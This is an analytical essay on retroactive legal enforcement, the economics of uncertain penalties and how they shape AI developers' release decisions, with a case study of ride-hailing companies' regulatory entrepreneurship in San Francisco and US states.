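# Retroactive enforcement and the incentive to deploy AI before the rules settle

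## What retroactive enforcement is and what a developer can do about it

Regulators and courts often judge a new product only after people have begun to use it. Lawyers call this after-the-fact (ex post) enforcement. An authority examines past conduct and responds with a fine, an order or a damages award. An advance (ex ante) rule sets a requirement, such as a licence, a compulsory test or a ban, before anyone acts. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), classes lawsuits for damages as both, since they compensate people who have suffered harm and give companies a reason to prevent it.

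Developers of artificial intelligence often face enforcement after the fact, partly because they release products faster than legislatures write rules for them. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by LawAI's count. A company that released a chatbot that year also had to obey privacy, consumer and copyright laws that legislators had written for other purposes. How those laws apply to the chatbot may stay unknown until a regulator or a court decides a case. The enforcement lag is the time between the start of a practice and a final, enforceable decision on it. During that lag, a developer has to choose whether to release and how much to tell the authorities.

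### Three meanings of "retroactive"

In the strict sense, a law is retroactive when a legislature applies it to conduct from before the law existed. For example, a 2027 statute that made developers pay damages for text they copied in 2024 would be retroactive.

An authority can also apply an old, general law for the first time to a practice that nobody had in mind when the law passed. The law's text doesn't change, but the company learns how it applies to its product only when the decision arrives. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, built its database by scraping billions of photographs from sites such as Facebook. People sued it under the privacy laws of several states, including a 2008 Illinois statute on biometric information, and the litigation led to a $50 million settlement.

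Finally, an agency can change how it interprets a law and hold companies to the new interpretation for things they did under the old one.

In AI, the most common of these is the first application of an old law to a new practice, which is the main subject here. Families have sued chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides and self-harm, and Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT under the EU's general data protection law. People can disagree about whether such cases are "retroactive". A regulator will say that the law was already in force and the company broke it, while the company will say that nobody could have told it beforehand that it was breaking the law. Both can be right, and how often that happens depends on how lawmakers wrote the law.

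### Rules and standards

Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, distinguishes a rule, where a specified fact settles the outcome, from a standard, where an adjudicator applies a general principle to all the circumstances. His example of a rule is a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which a driver can follow by checking the speedometer. His example of a standard is a law that tells people to drive "no faster than is reasonable", which leaves the driver to guess how a judge will later weigh the road and the weather. For Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, rules and standards differ only in timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while adjudicators decide what a standard requires afterwards. In his example, a rule lists the chemicals that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard only bans releasing "hazardous substances".

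The difference is a matter of degree, and a law can move from one form towards the other. If a court decides that a flat without heating is not "habitable", and later courts treat that decision as binding, landlords have a rule about heating even though the statute still contains only the word "habitable". This can also happen without a court ruling. Kaplow points out that if everyone knows judges will rely on a particular government study of dangerous chemicals, the study works almost like a rule. A regulator's informal guidance on training data could have the same effect for an AI developer.

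Standards tend to govern new technology before rules do, mainly because rules take more work to write in advance. Someone has to study the possible situations and decide each of them. That work is worthwhile when the same situation recurs thousands of times, as when dry cleaners dispose of solvent, but it is wasted if the situation never arises. Before a technology is in use, lawmakers can't tell which situations will be common. A rule can also become outdated. Korobkin imagines a safety device that is too expensive to be worth fitting one year and cheap enough the next. A rule that excused manufacturers for leaving it out would need amending after a year, while a standard that required cost-justified precautions would suit both years. So when a new product appears, the law already contains general words such as "fair" and "reasonable", and rules follow later if at all.

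Kaplow objects to this delay. Until a court sets a precedent, every company has to work out the law for itself, and courts often set precedents with little more information than they had at the outset. A government would probably learn more by commissioning a study than from the one case that happened to come up. Kaplow also thinks rules can be written while the facts are still changing, since legislatures write detailed tax codes and revise them often. His argument seems right for questions a study could answer, but it has less force where the important facts emerge only in use, as they do for at least some AI products.

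### The legal limits

Constitutional law protects companies from some legal surprises, mainly backdated statutes and sudden agency reversals. It offers much less protection against the first application of an old standard.

The US Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing ex post facto laws, which punish people for acts committed before the law existed. The Supreme Court applies that ban only to penal legislation. An AI developer usually has to worry about regulators' fines, damages and orders to change a product, which mostly fall under civil law.

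The leading case on applying civil statutes retroactively is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf left her job in 1986 after a colleague had repeatedly harassed her, at a time when the law did not allow damages for such harassment. In November 1991, with her appeal pending, a new federal statute allowed them, and she argued that it covered her case. The Court disagreed. Under its test, a judge first follows any express instruction from Congress about the period a statute covers. If there is none, the judge asks whether the statute would attach "new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment", for instance by raising a party's liability for past conduct. If it would, the judge presumes that Congress did not intend it to apply to those events.

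The presumption against retroactivity gives developers only limited protection. Congress can override it with clear language, so it could make companies pay compensation for past training runs, though the Court warned that backdated punitive damages would raise a serious constitutional question. Courts usually apply new procedural rules to pending cases. An order about future conduct is not retroactive in this sense, even when it responds to past events. By that logic, a statute that required companies to withdraw a certain kind of model starting next year could cover models already on sale, however much the companies had spent on them.

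Agencies have even more freedom to enforce retroactively. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court let the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, announce a new principle and apply it to the people whose case had raised it. The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. Under one plan, those purchases would have given them more than 10 per cent of the new common stock. They had concealed nothing, and no rule prohibited the purchases. The Commission still made them give up the stock at cost plus interest, because managers who trade during a reorganisation have a conflict of interest whether or not they abuse it.

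"Every case of first impression has a retroactive effect", the Court observed in *Chenery*, and judges must weigh that effect against the harm of a result that defeats the statute's purpose. The Court told agencies to make policy through general rules as far as possible, but let them go case by case where they could not have foreseen a problem, where they have too little experience to settle on a rule, or where the problem is too specialised for one. A novel AI product could easily meet all these conditions, which makes *Chenery* the decision that most exposes a developer. The managers in the case lost their profit even though they had acted in good faith. Lawson and Postell (2024) think the decision rests on "relatively flimsy foundations" (only four Justices joined the opinion) and that the constitutional doubts justify a strong presumption against agencies making law in this way. Under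 the conventional understanding, which they dispute, the presumption favours the agency.

The company's best reply is that it lacked fair notice. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc., et al* (2012) concerned indecent broadcasts. In 2001 the Commission, which regulates US broadcasting, published guidance that gave weight to whether a programme dwelt on the offending material or repeated it. In 2004 it decided that a single expletive could be enough, and it applied this new reading to programmes from 2002 and 2003. It fined ABC and its affiliated stations nearly $1.24 million for about seven seconds of nudity in a police drama, although an earlier ruling had allowed thirty seconds of nudity as "very brief". The Court set the orders aside because the broadcasters had not been given fair notice. It added that such an abrupt change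 would fail on any subject, though the case for notice is strongest where speech is at stake. The Commission remained free to change its policy for the future.

The broadcasters won because earlier guidance and rulings had allowed similar material. A company with a novel product seldom has such guidance or rulings to cite, because its regulator has usually said nothing about products like it. The company can still argue that the statute is too vague for anyone to follow, but that argument is harder to win when the statute uses a word like "reasonable", which courts have long applied.

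European law has comparable limits and much the same gap. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states to convict people of acts that weren't offences at the time, or to impose a heavier penalty than the one then in force. The *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), prepared by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, explains how the judges apply it. They decide for themselves what counts as criminal, based on the label in national law, the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty, so a government can't escape the article merely by calling a heavy fine administrative. Otherwise the article does little to help businesses. The judges expect professionals to take legal advice and special care, and they held that a French supermarket manager should have known he risked prosecution for selling medicinal products. When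 national courts interpret an offence for the first time, the Court generally treats the result as foreseeable if it fits the essence of the offence. Defendants also can't escape liability merely because others did the same thing and weren't punished, so an AI lab couldn't defend itself just by showing that other labs scraped the web too.

The Court still enforces Article 7. The European Criminal Bar Association reports in *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026) that the Grand Chamber found a breach by 11 votes to six in May 2026. That case concerned a conviction for membership of an armed terrorist organisation, which is very different from a fine over training data.

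In the European Union, the principle of legal certainty serves the same purpose as the *Landgraf* presumption in the United States. The European Court of Justice held in *Joined cases C-260/91 and C-261/91* (1993) that a measure generally cannot take effect before its publication unless its purpose demands it and the authorities respect people's legitimate expectations. The Court found the backdating of a charge on Spanish milk powder unlawful because the Commission had given no special reasons for it. Legal certainty also requires EU legislation to be clear and its application foreseeable, as the Court held the same year in *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (1993). But when the Court interprets a provision already in force, its interpretation ordinarily applies to past dealings as well, and the Court limits that effect only in exceptional cases, to protect people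 who acted in good faith.

### Four choices for a developer

Suppose a lab has trained a language model on ten million web pages and a large collection of scanned books. Its lawyers can't agree whether the copying was lawful. The statute allows copying if the use is "fair", but no court has applied it to training a model, and the regulator has published no guidance. None of the limits above would prevent a court from deciding in three years that the copying was unlawful from the start.

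The lab can release the model and say nothing about the data. It earns revenue at once, and authors who don't know their books were in the collection are unlikely to sue. But if the facts come out, the silence may look like concealment, and the lab will already have sold a lot of what the court objects to.

A developer can release the model and publish a list of its sources. Regulators and authors then learn early what the developer has done, and they may complain while the problem is still cheap to fix. But the list may also give the developer's opponents evidence against it.

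Seeking clearance means asking the regulator for an opinion, or a court for a ruling, before release. Kaplow notes that such a decision saves a company from waiting for a precedent. The answer may take a long time and may be no. If it is yes and other labs can rely on it, they benefit without having paid to get it.

Or the lab can wait until a court or legislature has settled the matter. Waiting does not undo the copying that has already happened, but it keeps the damage small. In the meantime, the lab loses revenue and users to rivals. Waiting also works only if another lab releases a model and gets sued, because courts clarify a standard mainly by deciding cases.

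Which course looks best depends on what an early release would earn and on the expected penalty, which is the size of a possible penalty multiplied by its probability and reduced for delay.

Scholars disagree about whether unsettled rules encourage or discourage early release. Some think a company gains by releasing early because it will have customers, money and political allies by the time a decision comes. It may also plan from the start to get the law changed, a strategy known as regulatory entrepreneurship. Others fear that cautious companies will hold back useful products because they cannot find out what is allowed, while agencies make policy through cases against individual firms, which critics call regulation by enforcement. Defenders of after-the-fact judgment reply that a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will take care before release, even without a detailed rule.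 The answer depends on whether a developer, when it releases a product, expects a later judgment to come soon enough and cost enough to outweigh the gains of going early, and whether it can predict that judgment well enough for care to make a difference.

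## How an uncertain later penalty changes a firm's decision

A developer that expects a later judgment has to decide what that prospect is worth today. In the simplest model it has two choices, to release now or to wait. Suppose a lab would earn $150 million by releasing its language model now, and $50 million by waiting and then releasing a version trained only on licensed text. Releasing now is worth an extra $100 million, but it may turn out to be unlawful. If the lab cares only about the average outcome (economists call such a firm risk-neutral), it releases now when

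extra gain > p × f ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here p is the probability of a penalty, f is its size, t is the number of years before the lab has to pay, and r is the yearly return the lab can earn on its money in the meantime. The right-hand side is the expected penalty.

Suppose a lab would gain $100 million by releasing now, but faces a 0.3 probability of a $200 million penalty in four years. If the lab can earn 10 per cent a year on its money, the expected penalty of $60 million is equivalent to about $41 million today, so the lab releases. It would wait only if the probability of the penalty exceeded about 0.73. If the penalty were due immediately, the lab would wait at any probability above 0.5. The delay alone therefore leads the lab to release when the probability is between 0.5 and about 0.73.

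The lab's decision depends on how likely it believes a penalty is. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, note that if a regulator spends more on catching offenders, people may take a while to notice and change their behaviour. They also explain why mistaken penalties weaken deterrence. Suppose the lab faced a 10 per cent chance of the same penalty even after waiting, because a regulator might wrongly object to the licensed version. Releasing now would then add only 20 percentage points of risk, and the extra expected penalty for doing so would fall from $41 million to about $27 million.

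This model is too crude because it gives the lab no way to lower the probability of a penalty by behaving better. A real lab also chooses how much of the web to scrape, how long to test and how many users to admit, and each choice affects how a court will later judge the lab.

### How far to push

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, let the firm choose a level of conduct, x, on a continuous scale. A higher x increases both the firm's benefit, B(x), and the expected harm to others, L(x). One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway gains by running more trains or spending less on spark arresters, and x is the resulting risk of fire. The best level for society, x*, is where a small increase in x adds as much to the harm as to the benefit, so B′(x*) = L′(x*), where the prime mark means the rate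 of change.

A firm that exceeds the legal limit x* pays for all the harm it causes, L(x), while a firm that stays within it pays nothing. If everyone knows the limit, the firm goes exactly that far, because stopping sooner would give up profit and going further would cost the firm more than it gained.

Now suppose the firm doesn't know where a court will put the limit. F(x) is the probability that the limit turns out to be below x, which is also the probability that the firm has to pay. Its expected profit is

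B(x) − F(x)L(x)

A small increase in x changes this by B′(x) − F(x)L′(x) − F′(x)L(x). At x*, B′ and L′ are equal, so the expression becomes

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

If the result is positive, the firm gains by going further than society would want (undercompliance). If it is negative, the firm does better by stopping short of that point (overcompliance).

The first term is the firm's incentive to go further. Going slightly further adds harm L′, and with probability 1 − F the court finds no violation and somebody else bears that harm. Older theories of deterrence considered only this effect, so they predicted that uncertainty would always make firms too bold. The second term discourages the firm from going further, because doing so also raises the probability of liability by F′, and a liable firm pays all of L, including the harm it would have done even at a lawful level. A firm can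 therefore be very cautious about even a small step.

That second term depends on how the law measures damages. Under an incremental rule, a firm past the limit pays only L(x) − L(z), the harm beyond what the lawful level z would have caused. For copyright, this would mean charging a lab only for the books it copied beyond some permitted number. A firm just past the limit then owes almost nothing, so it would save little by returning to the limit. Because the second term disappears and the first is never negative, Calfee and Craswell conclude that an incremental rule can lead only to undercompliance.

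A simple example shows how large these effects can be. Let B = 2x − x²/2 and L = x²/2, so x* = 1. Suppose the court's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 − w and 1 + w. Then w measures the uncertainty, and the average limit equals x* for every w.

| Uncertainty (w) | Firm's choice if it pays the full harm | Chance that it has to pay | Firm's choice if it pays only the incremental harm |
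|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0% | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 31% | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 55% | 1.24 |

When w is 0.15, the firm keeps to the lowest limit a court might set and takes no risk of a penalty. At 0.25 it accepts some risk but is still too cautious. At 1 it takes too much risk, even though it will more likely than not pay the penalty. When the band of possible limits is narrow, a small step back greatly reduces the firm's chance of a penalty, but when the band is wide, the same step barely changes it. The same penalty can therefore over-deter when uncertainty is slight and under-deter when it is wide. The switch from too much caution to too little happens at 0.5 for these curves, and other curves would move it.

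For a new technology such as AI, the range of standards a court might apply is widest in the early years. A lab that can't tell whether a court will allow all scraping or hardly any is more likely to take too little care than too much. Once a few decisions have narrowed the range, the same lab may become more careful than it needs to be.

Calfee and Craswell also find that a firm's response depends on how much harm is expected even from ideal conduct. If that harm is large, crossing the limit carries a large expected liability and firms tend to overcomply. If ideal conduct would reduce the risk almost to zero, the expected liability is small and they tend to undercomply. These results assume risk-neutral firms, and in an appendix they show that risk aversion makes firms more cautious.

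The basic equations don't include the enforcement lag, but it is easy to add. With the same four-year lag and 10 per cent discount rate, the firm counts each dollar of damages as about 68 cents. At w = 0.25 its choice rises from 0.90 to 0.99, which removes almost all of the excess caution. At w = 1 it rises from 1.10 to 1.23. A slow court can therefore correct overcompliance by accident, but it makes undercompliance worse.

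### Why a bigger penalty may not be the answer

When firms often escape punishment, the usual advice is to raise the penalty for those that are caught. Polinsky and Shavell show that if a violation does harm h and the probability of a fine is p, the best fine is h/p, because the expected fine then equals the harm. They trace the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

*Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) illustrates how an uncertain penalty weakens a firm's incentive to prevent harm. In its example, a firm has a 1 per cent risk of a toxic leak, which would do $6 million of damage, or $5 million if the firm changed its operations. The change saves society $10,000 on average, so it is worth making if it costs less than that. But if the firm has only a one-in-four chance of paying after a leak, the change saves the firm only $2,500 on average, so the firm may not make it. Multiplying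 damages by four restores the incentive to $10,000.

The example works because the chance of paying is one in four whatever the firm does. Craswell objects that in most legal regimes worse conduct is more likely to be punished. Better conduct then reduces both the size of the penalty and the chance of paying it, so a multiplier that ignores the second effect is too large.

In the worked example above, a firm at x* has an even chance of liability, so the traditional formula gives a damages multiplier of two. Under the full-harm rule, doubling damages makes the firm pull back to 0.77 when w is 0.25 and to 0.87 when w is 1, both well short of the ideal. The right multiplier is two-thirds in the first case, which cuts damages by a third, and four-thirds in the second. Doubling is exactly right only under the incremental rule.

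A legislator who sees firms escape punishment can't infer that the penalty is too low. Calfee and Craswell suggest moving the announced standard instead of changing the penalty. If firms overcomply, a looser standard will generally lead them to relax somewhat, though by less than the standard moves. Either correction requires an estimate of how courts' decisions will vary around the standard, and Calfee and Craswell admit that very little is known about that.

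Craswell also points out that few legal systems set a multiplier case by case. American antitrust law triples everyone's damages, and many regulators charge a fixed fine for each type of violation. A fixed fine may need to be above or below h/p, depending on how quickly the chance of punishment rises as conduct gets worse.

A firm may also be unable to pay the fine. If a release could do $10 billion of harm and the chance of a penalty were one in ten, the formula would give a fine of $100 billion, which would bankrupt most companies. Polinsky and Shavell note that an authority can deter firms just as well with smaller fines if it penalises the dangerous act itself, whether or not harm follows. In their example, the authority fines the owner of a substandard chemical tank instead of waiting for the tank to rupture. An authority can also raise p, the chance of a penalty, by inspecting more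 or by reducing fines for firms that report themselves.

### When firms have different reasons to act

Calfee and Craswell assume that all firms have the same costs and benefits. If firms differ, uncertainty also affects which of them go ahead. Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, argues that this effect can be beneficial.

His main example comes from EU competition law, which exempts certain agreements between companies, such as exclusive dealing, if the companies' market shares are below 30 per cent. A company knows its own share, but the European Commission may define the market differently and calculate a different share. Suppose company A has a share of 25 per cent and little to gain from an agreement, while company B has a share of 35 per cent and much to gain. If the Commission measured perfectly, A would sign because it was exempt and B would not, even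 though B's agreement might be more valuable.

Now suppose the measurement is uncertain and the penalty is 100. A gains 10 from its agreement and has a 20 per cent chance that the Commission finds it over the limit. Its expected penalty is 20, so it doesn't sign. B gains 90 and has an 80 per cent chance of a penalty. Its expected penalty is 80, so it signs. Uncertainty deters the agreement with low benefits but not the one with high benefits, even though the Commission knows nothing about either company's profits.

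Lang proves that a limited amount of this uncertainty raises total welfare if the authority sets the threshold correctly. In his numerical examples, the largest possible gain over a perfectly certain threshold ranges from 30 to 305 per cent. He chose convenient distributions and a penalty high enough to stop every firm, so these figures show that the effect can be large, but not how large it would be in a real market.

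Lang's model fits AI least well in how it treats benefits. It assumes that a firm's private gain is at least partly a gain to society, and that firms in the same circumstances do the same expected harm whatever their gain. But a lab may want to release a product mainly to take customers from a rival, which benefits the lab much more than anyone else. Under uncertainty, the labs that release would then be those with the most to gain from the race, not necessarily those with the most useful products. Lang also leaves out effects over time. He notes that firms may experiment more when the law is unclear, and that one firm can pay the penalty in a test case while all the others learn from the ruling.

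Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion about care. Under a clear standard, firms with very different costs all do exactly what the law requires, since further care brings them no further benefit. Under a vague standard, any extra care reduces the risk of liability, so firms that can take care cheaply take more of it. They also argue that people who don't know what is "reasonable" guess partly from their own situation. A lab with a large testing team will tend to assume that courts expect a lot of testing, and so will do more of it.

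That is reassuring if firms guess honestly. In the model, firms reason correctly from what they know, but a lab eager to release has a motive to decide that its own modest testing is normal for the industry. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci also leave out how much of an activity firms undertake, which for AI would include how many models they release.

### Not knowing the law and not knowing the odds

The formula at the start combines every kind of doubt into one probability, p, so a p of 0.3 has the same effect whether it is 0.3 because the regulator rarely notices violations or because nobody knows what the law requires. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, separate these two kinds of doubt and find that they affect firms differently.

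Under targeted enforcement, an authority is more likely to act the further a firm falls short. For example, a livestock farm that must avoid being a "significant" polluter has to guess how much waste to capture. In a simplified version, the probability of a penalty equals the shortfall, and the farm captures 60 per cent of its waste. If the regulator certainly requires 60 per cent, the farm is safe. If the requirement is equally likely to be 40 or 80 per cent, the farm has a 20-point shortfall half of the time, so its chance of a penalty is 10 per cent. If the requirement is equally likely to be 20 or 100 per cent, the chance is 20 per cent. The average requirement is always 60 per cent, but the farm is worse off each time the range widens, because it gains nothing from a more lenient requirement and is more likely to be penalised under a stricter one. It can adjust how much waste it captures,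 but that recovers only a small part of the loss. The same happens if the authority always acts but charges more for a larger shortfall.

A risk-neutral lab loses from not knowing what a rule means by "fair", but not from uncertainty about how often inspectors will come or how large the fine will be, as long as it knows the average of each. For example, it doesn't need to know exactly how many investigators a regulator will hire next year if it knows the average number to expect.

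The result reverses when a firm needs permission first and a cautious regulator approves only proposals that clear the standard easily. A firm that is refused is no worse off for missing the standard by a wide margin, but it will be approved if the standard turns out to be very lenient, so it prefers vaguer law. Labs that seek clearance may therefore have less interest in clear rules than labs that release without it and risk a later penalty.

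Baker and Raskolnikov support their main result with a survey in which the accounting firm Grant Thornton asked 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions whether they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. Three-quarters said yes. That fits the theory, but it would also fit ordinary risk aversion, which they acknowledge can arise in companies for other reasons. Saying yes also did not commit a business to paying higher taxes.

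The model measures how much a firm loses from vague law, not how the firm responds. A lab can be worse off under an unclear statute and still release on the same day if the profit is large enough. Companies' complaints about uncertainty are therefore weak evidence that it is holding products back.

### The value of waiting

A lab that waits may also learn something. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates the value of learning with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will go to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth $300 after costs, but waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today. A firm that builds now gives up the extra $86, which is the value of being able to decide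 after the new price is known.

This matters only if the firm can't get its money back and can postpone the decision. It also depends on the factory's cost. Below $642, the profit lost in a year's delay outweighs the value of waiting, so the firm should build at once. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* states that, in general, a firm should go ahead only when delay costs more than the expected value of the information it would bring. That value can be large. In simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986), firms often did best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost.

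A lab may benefit from waiting for a ruling, much as other firms wait for news about prices. If the ruling is favourable, the lab releases its product. If it isn't, the lab has avoided a penalty and the expense of withdrawing a product customers rely on. So legal uncertainty can slow a lab down even when its expected penalty is small.

Grenadier (2002) finds that competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting, and Pindyck mentions that a firm may not be able to wait if a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one. The lab in the first example would have earned $50 million after waiting. If a rival would take the market while it waited and leave it with nothing, the extra gain from releasing now is the full $150 million. A $200 million penalty due in four years is worth about $137 million today, so the lab would release even if it were certain to pay. Among frontier labs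 the danger may also be shared, and races of that kind need their own model, such as the one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

But rivals don't always hurry each other. *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) models two firms in a market where the second to enter benefits from the first one's experience. Each waits for the other to go first, and both enter too late. A legal test case is similar, because other labs can learn from the first defendant's case. Which effect is stronger for a given product probably depends on whether the first lab to release keeps its customers after the law becomes clear. If it does, labs will race to be first, but if users can switch easily, a lab might sensibly let another lab face the lawsuit.

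A firm can also start with a limited trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 paper, models companies that can learn from a trial of AI before making the larger decision. A lab can do much the same by giving a new model to a few thousand users. The trial will show the lab what the product does and what people will pay for it, but the lab may not learn how the law applies, because regulators and claimants with limited budgets have little reason to pursue something that small.

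## The view that moving first pays: ride-hailing

A service with millions of users may escape enforcement as easily as a small trial, because stopping it would anger too many voters. A company that expects legal trouble can therefore try to grow so fast that, by the time the authorities act, they would rather change the law than enforce it. The simple model of expected penalties omits this possibility because it treats the law as fixed.

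*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) gave the strategy its name. Ordinary lobbying is more defensive. American car makers, for example, have long fought fuel-efficiency standards, but they were not founded on a plan to repeal them. Uber, the leading example of a regulatory entrepreneur, connects passengers with nearby drivers through an app and takes a share of each fare. When Uber started, most American cities regulated taxis heavily, and many limited their number and fixed their fares.

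### How a company gets the law changed

The company starts by entering the market without asking permission. Because law often lags behind technology, it can argue that lawmakers never had its product in mind, even where the words of a statute seem to forbid the product. An outsider often can't tell whether the company believes this argument. Barry and Pollman think such companies care less about being right about the law than about continuing to operate for as long as the argument lasts.

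Next the company tries to become "too big to ban". Uber cut its fares so far in some cities that it was paying part of the cost of each ride. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, explained the timing using Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to travellers. Opponents would have to organise, and legislators would have to debate, draft and pass a rule, before anyone could enforce it. He expected that by then Airbnb would be an established global business with the public on its side.

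The company then asks its users for political help. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a limit on new ride-hailing cars. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed 25-minute waits and led users to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. The mayor dropped the proposal after Uber also agreed to give the city data for a congestion study.

The last step is a law that suits the product, although a regulator's credible promise not to enforce the old law is enough. A statute can fit one company closely. Tesla wanted to sell cars directly to customers instead of through dealers, and it won a New Jersey law that in practice covered only Tesla.

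Few businesses can do all this. A company has to add users quickly and cheaply, which is easy for a software firm but hard for an advertising agency. It needs frequent contact with those users, and it helps to know where they live so that it can direct their complaints to the right politician. It also helps if some users are well off, because American policy is more likely to change when high earners want it to, and if others have sympathetic stories. Uber had both affluent passengers and drivers who needed the money. Tesla's cheapest car cost $70,000 for a long time, and its customers won less sympathy.

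Whether moving first pays also depends on the kind of law. A company can treat a modest fine as a business expense, but not a prison sentence for its executives. Running an unlicensed money transfer business is a felony in some states, and Barry and Pollman report that this has made mobile payment companies more careful. City and state laws are easier to change than national ones, because campaigns cost less and a company can start where its chances are best. When Portland, Oregon, resisted Uber in 2014, the company opened in the surrounding suburbs and increased the pressure on the city.

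Judges are also less likely than politicians to give in to pressure from a company's users. Napster, a music-sharing service, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, both lost copyright cases in federal court and went bankrupt. The lawsuit had brought Napster more users, but they were no help once it lost. AI developers accused of copying their training data face the same law in the same courts. A long case can still help a defendant by giving it time to grow and lobby, and some defendants win outright, as the makers of video recorders did in the Supreme Court in 1984.

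A regulatory entrepreneur needs investors who will tolerate years of losses, which is one reason most are start-ups. Another is that an established firm has a profitable business that a change in the law might damage. Ride-hailing companies also had a commercial reason to grow quickly. As Deighton-Smith explains in work for the OECD, passengers care about waiting times, so a service needs many drivers before it can compete. Rapid growth is therefore weak evidence that a company was trying to become too big to ban.

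### Lyft and Sidecar go first

San Francisco was a promising place to start ride-hailing because its taxi service was poor. In a 2001 study, researchers telephoned for a taxi 588 times and only 237 taxis came. *How Ridesourcing went from 'Rogue' to Mainstream in San Francisco* (Flores Dewey and Rayle, 2016) describes how the city's rules gave way. Uber launched in 2010 with professional drivers in licensed limousines, and regulators gave it fairly little attention, although the company reportedly ignored an early order to stop.

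In 2012 two smaller companies, Lyft and Sidecar, let people without a commercial licence carry passengers in their own cars. City and state regulators considered this illegal and ordered them to stop. In November the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses limousines, also fined Lyft, Sidecar and Uber $20,000 each. Lyft and Sidecar carried on, and the regulators never enforced their orders.

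Uber had stayed out of unlicensed rides because it feared that its drivers might face fines or criminal charges, according to The Next Web's *Uber stands up to resistant ridesharing regulators* (2013). On 12 April 2013 Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, announced a new policy in a white paper, *Principled Innovation* (2013). He wrote that regulators in most cities had chosen not to act against unlicensed drivers, and that Uber had kept out of this one-sided competition "to its own disadvantage". He described Lyft and Sidecar as betting that Uber would be too wary of regulators to follow them, and that regulators would be unable to act before the newcomers had "a critical mass of consumer support".

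Uber then decided that if a competitor operated in a city for 30 days without direct enforcement against its drivers, Uber would treat this as "tacit approval" and launch its own service. It would stay out if there was clear and consistent enforcement within those 30 days. It also promised insurance of at least $1 million per incident and stricter background checks than local regulators required of commercial drivers.

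The white paper is unusually direct evidence of how a firm can abandon its caution when a rival enters the market and goes unpunished. Each month that Lyft operated freely made a penalty for Uber look less likely and reduced what Uber could expect to earn by waiting, because drivers were signing up with its rivals. Kalanick told an interviewer that if somebody had an advantage in getting supply, "I'm not going to just let that happen". The document is public advocacy, so Uber had reasons to present itself as a reluctant follower, but it did go on to launch the service as UberX.

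By Uber's own account, a city could have kept both companies out by acting promptly against Lyft. A city that spent two months gathering evidence would have lost that chance without deciding anything. Regulators may be silent because they approve, because they are short of staff, or because they are unsure which agency is responsible.

Uber made no promise about what it would do if a regulator acted against the company. When Virginia ordered it to stop, it sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds emailed him. Within 48 hours, the state's transportation secretary told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers. In Paris, Uber kept its unlicensed service running after a new law made it illegal, and paid its drivers' fines.

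In September 2013, the California Public Utilities Commission created a legal category, the transportation network company, which could add drivers without limit and set its own fares if it met certain safety requirements. These included background checks and $1 million of insurance, much as Uber had proposed in April. Within about a year of the first orders to stop, California had changed its rules to allow the service.

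The companies' size can't fully explain this victory. Flores Dewey and Rayle note that the companies' lobbying operation was much weaker in 2012 and 2013 than it later became. They give politicians much of the credit. Mayor Ed Lee's office, which saw technology firms as a source of growth, protected the services from the city's transport agency. At state level, the Commission's president, Michael Peevey, overrode the staff who had issued the orders. A company that copied Uber's tactics in a city without such allies might have fared much worse.

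Being first did not guarantee success either. Sidecar raised about $35 million, against Uber's $6.9 billion, and closed at the end of 2015. Uber ended up with about 70 per cent of the American market. The industry gained by betting that regulators would be slow, but most of the gain went to Uber, which had waited while smaller rivals tested the law.

### Winning over the states

Other states soon copied California. Twenty-two had adopted similar rules by July 2015, and by early 2018, according to Sachs, 41 had passed laws of the kind Uber wanted. These laws often overrode stricter city rules. The National Employment Law Project's *Uber State Interference* (2018), a critical report written with the Partnership for Working Families, describes this as a deliberate strategy to escape local regulation and strip drivers of rights.

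Deerfield and Elert (2023), in *Entrepreneurship and Regulatory Voids*, measured the time in each US state between the local arrival of ride-hailing, which was often illegal, and the first state law that permitted it. States that already regulated business lightly legalised it faster. A company choosing where to break a rule would therefore do best in a state with few rules. The study covers states that the companies had already entered, so it can't show how long legislators would have taken if the companies had asked first.

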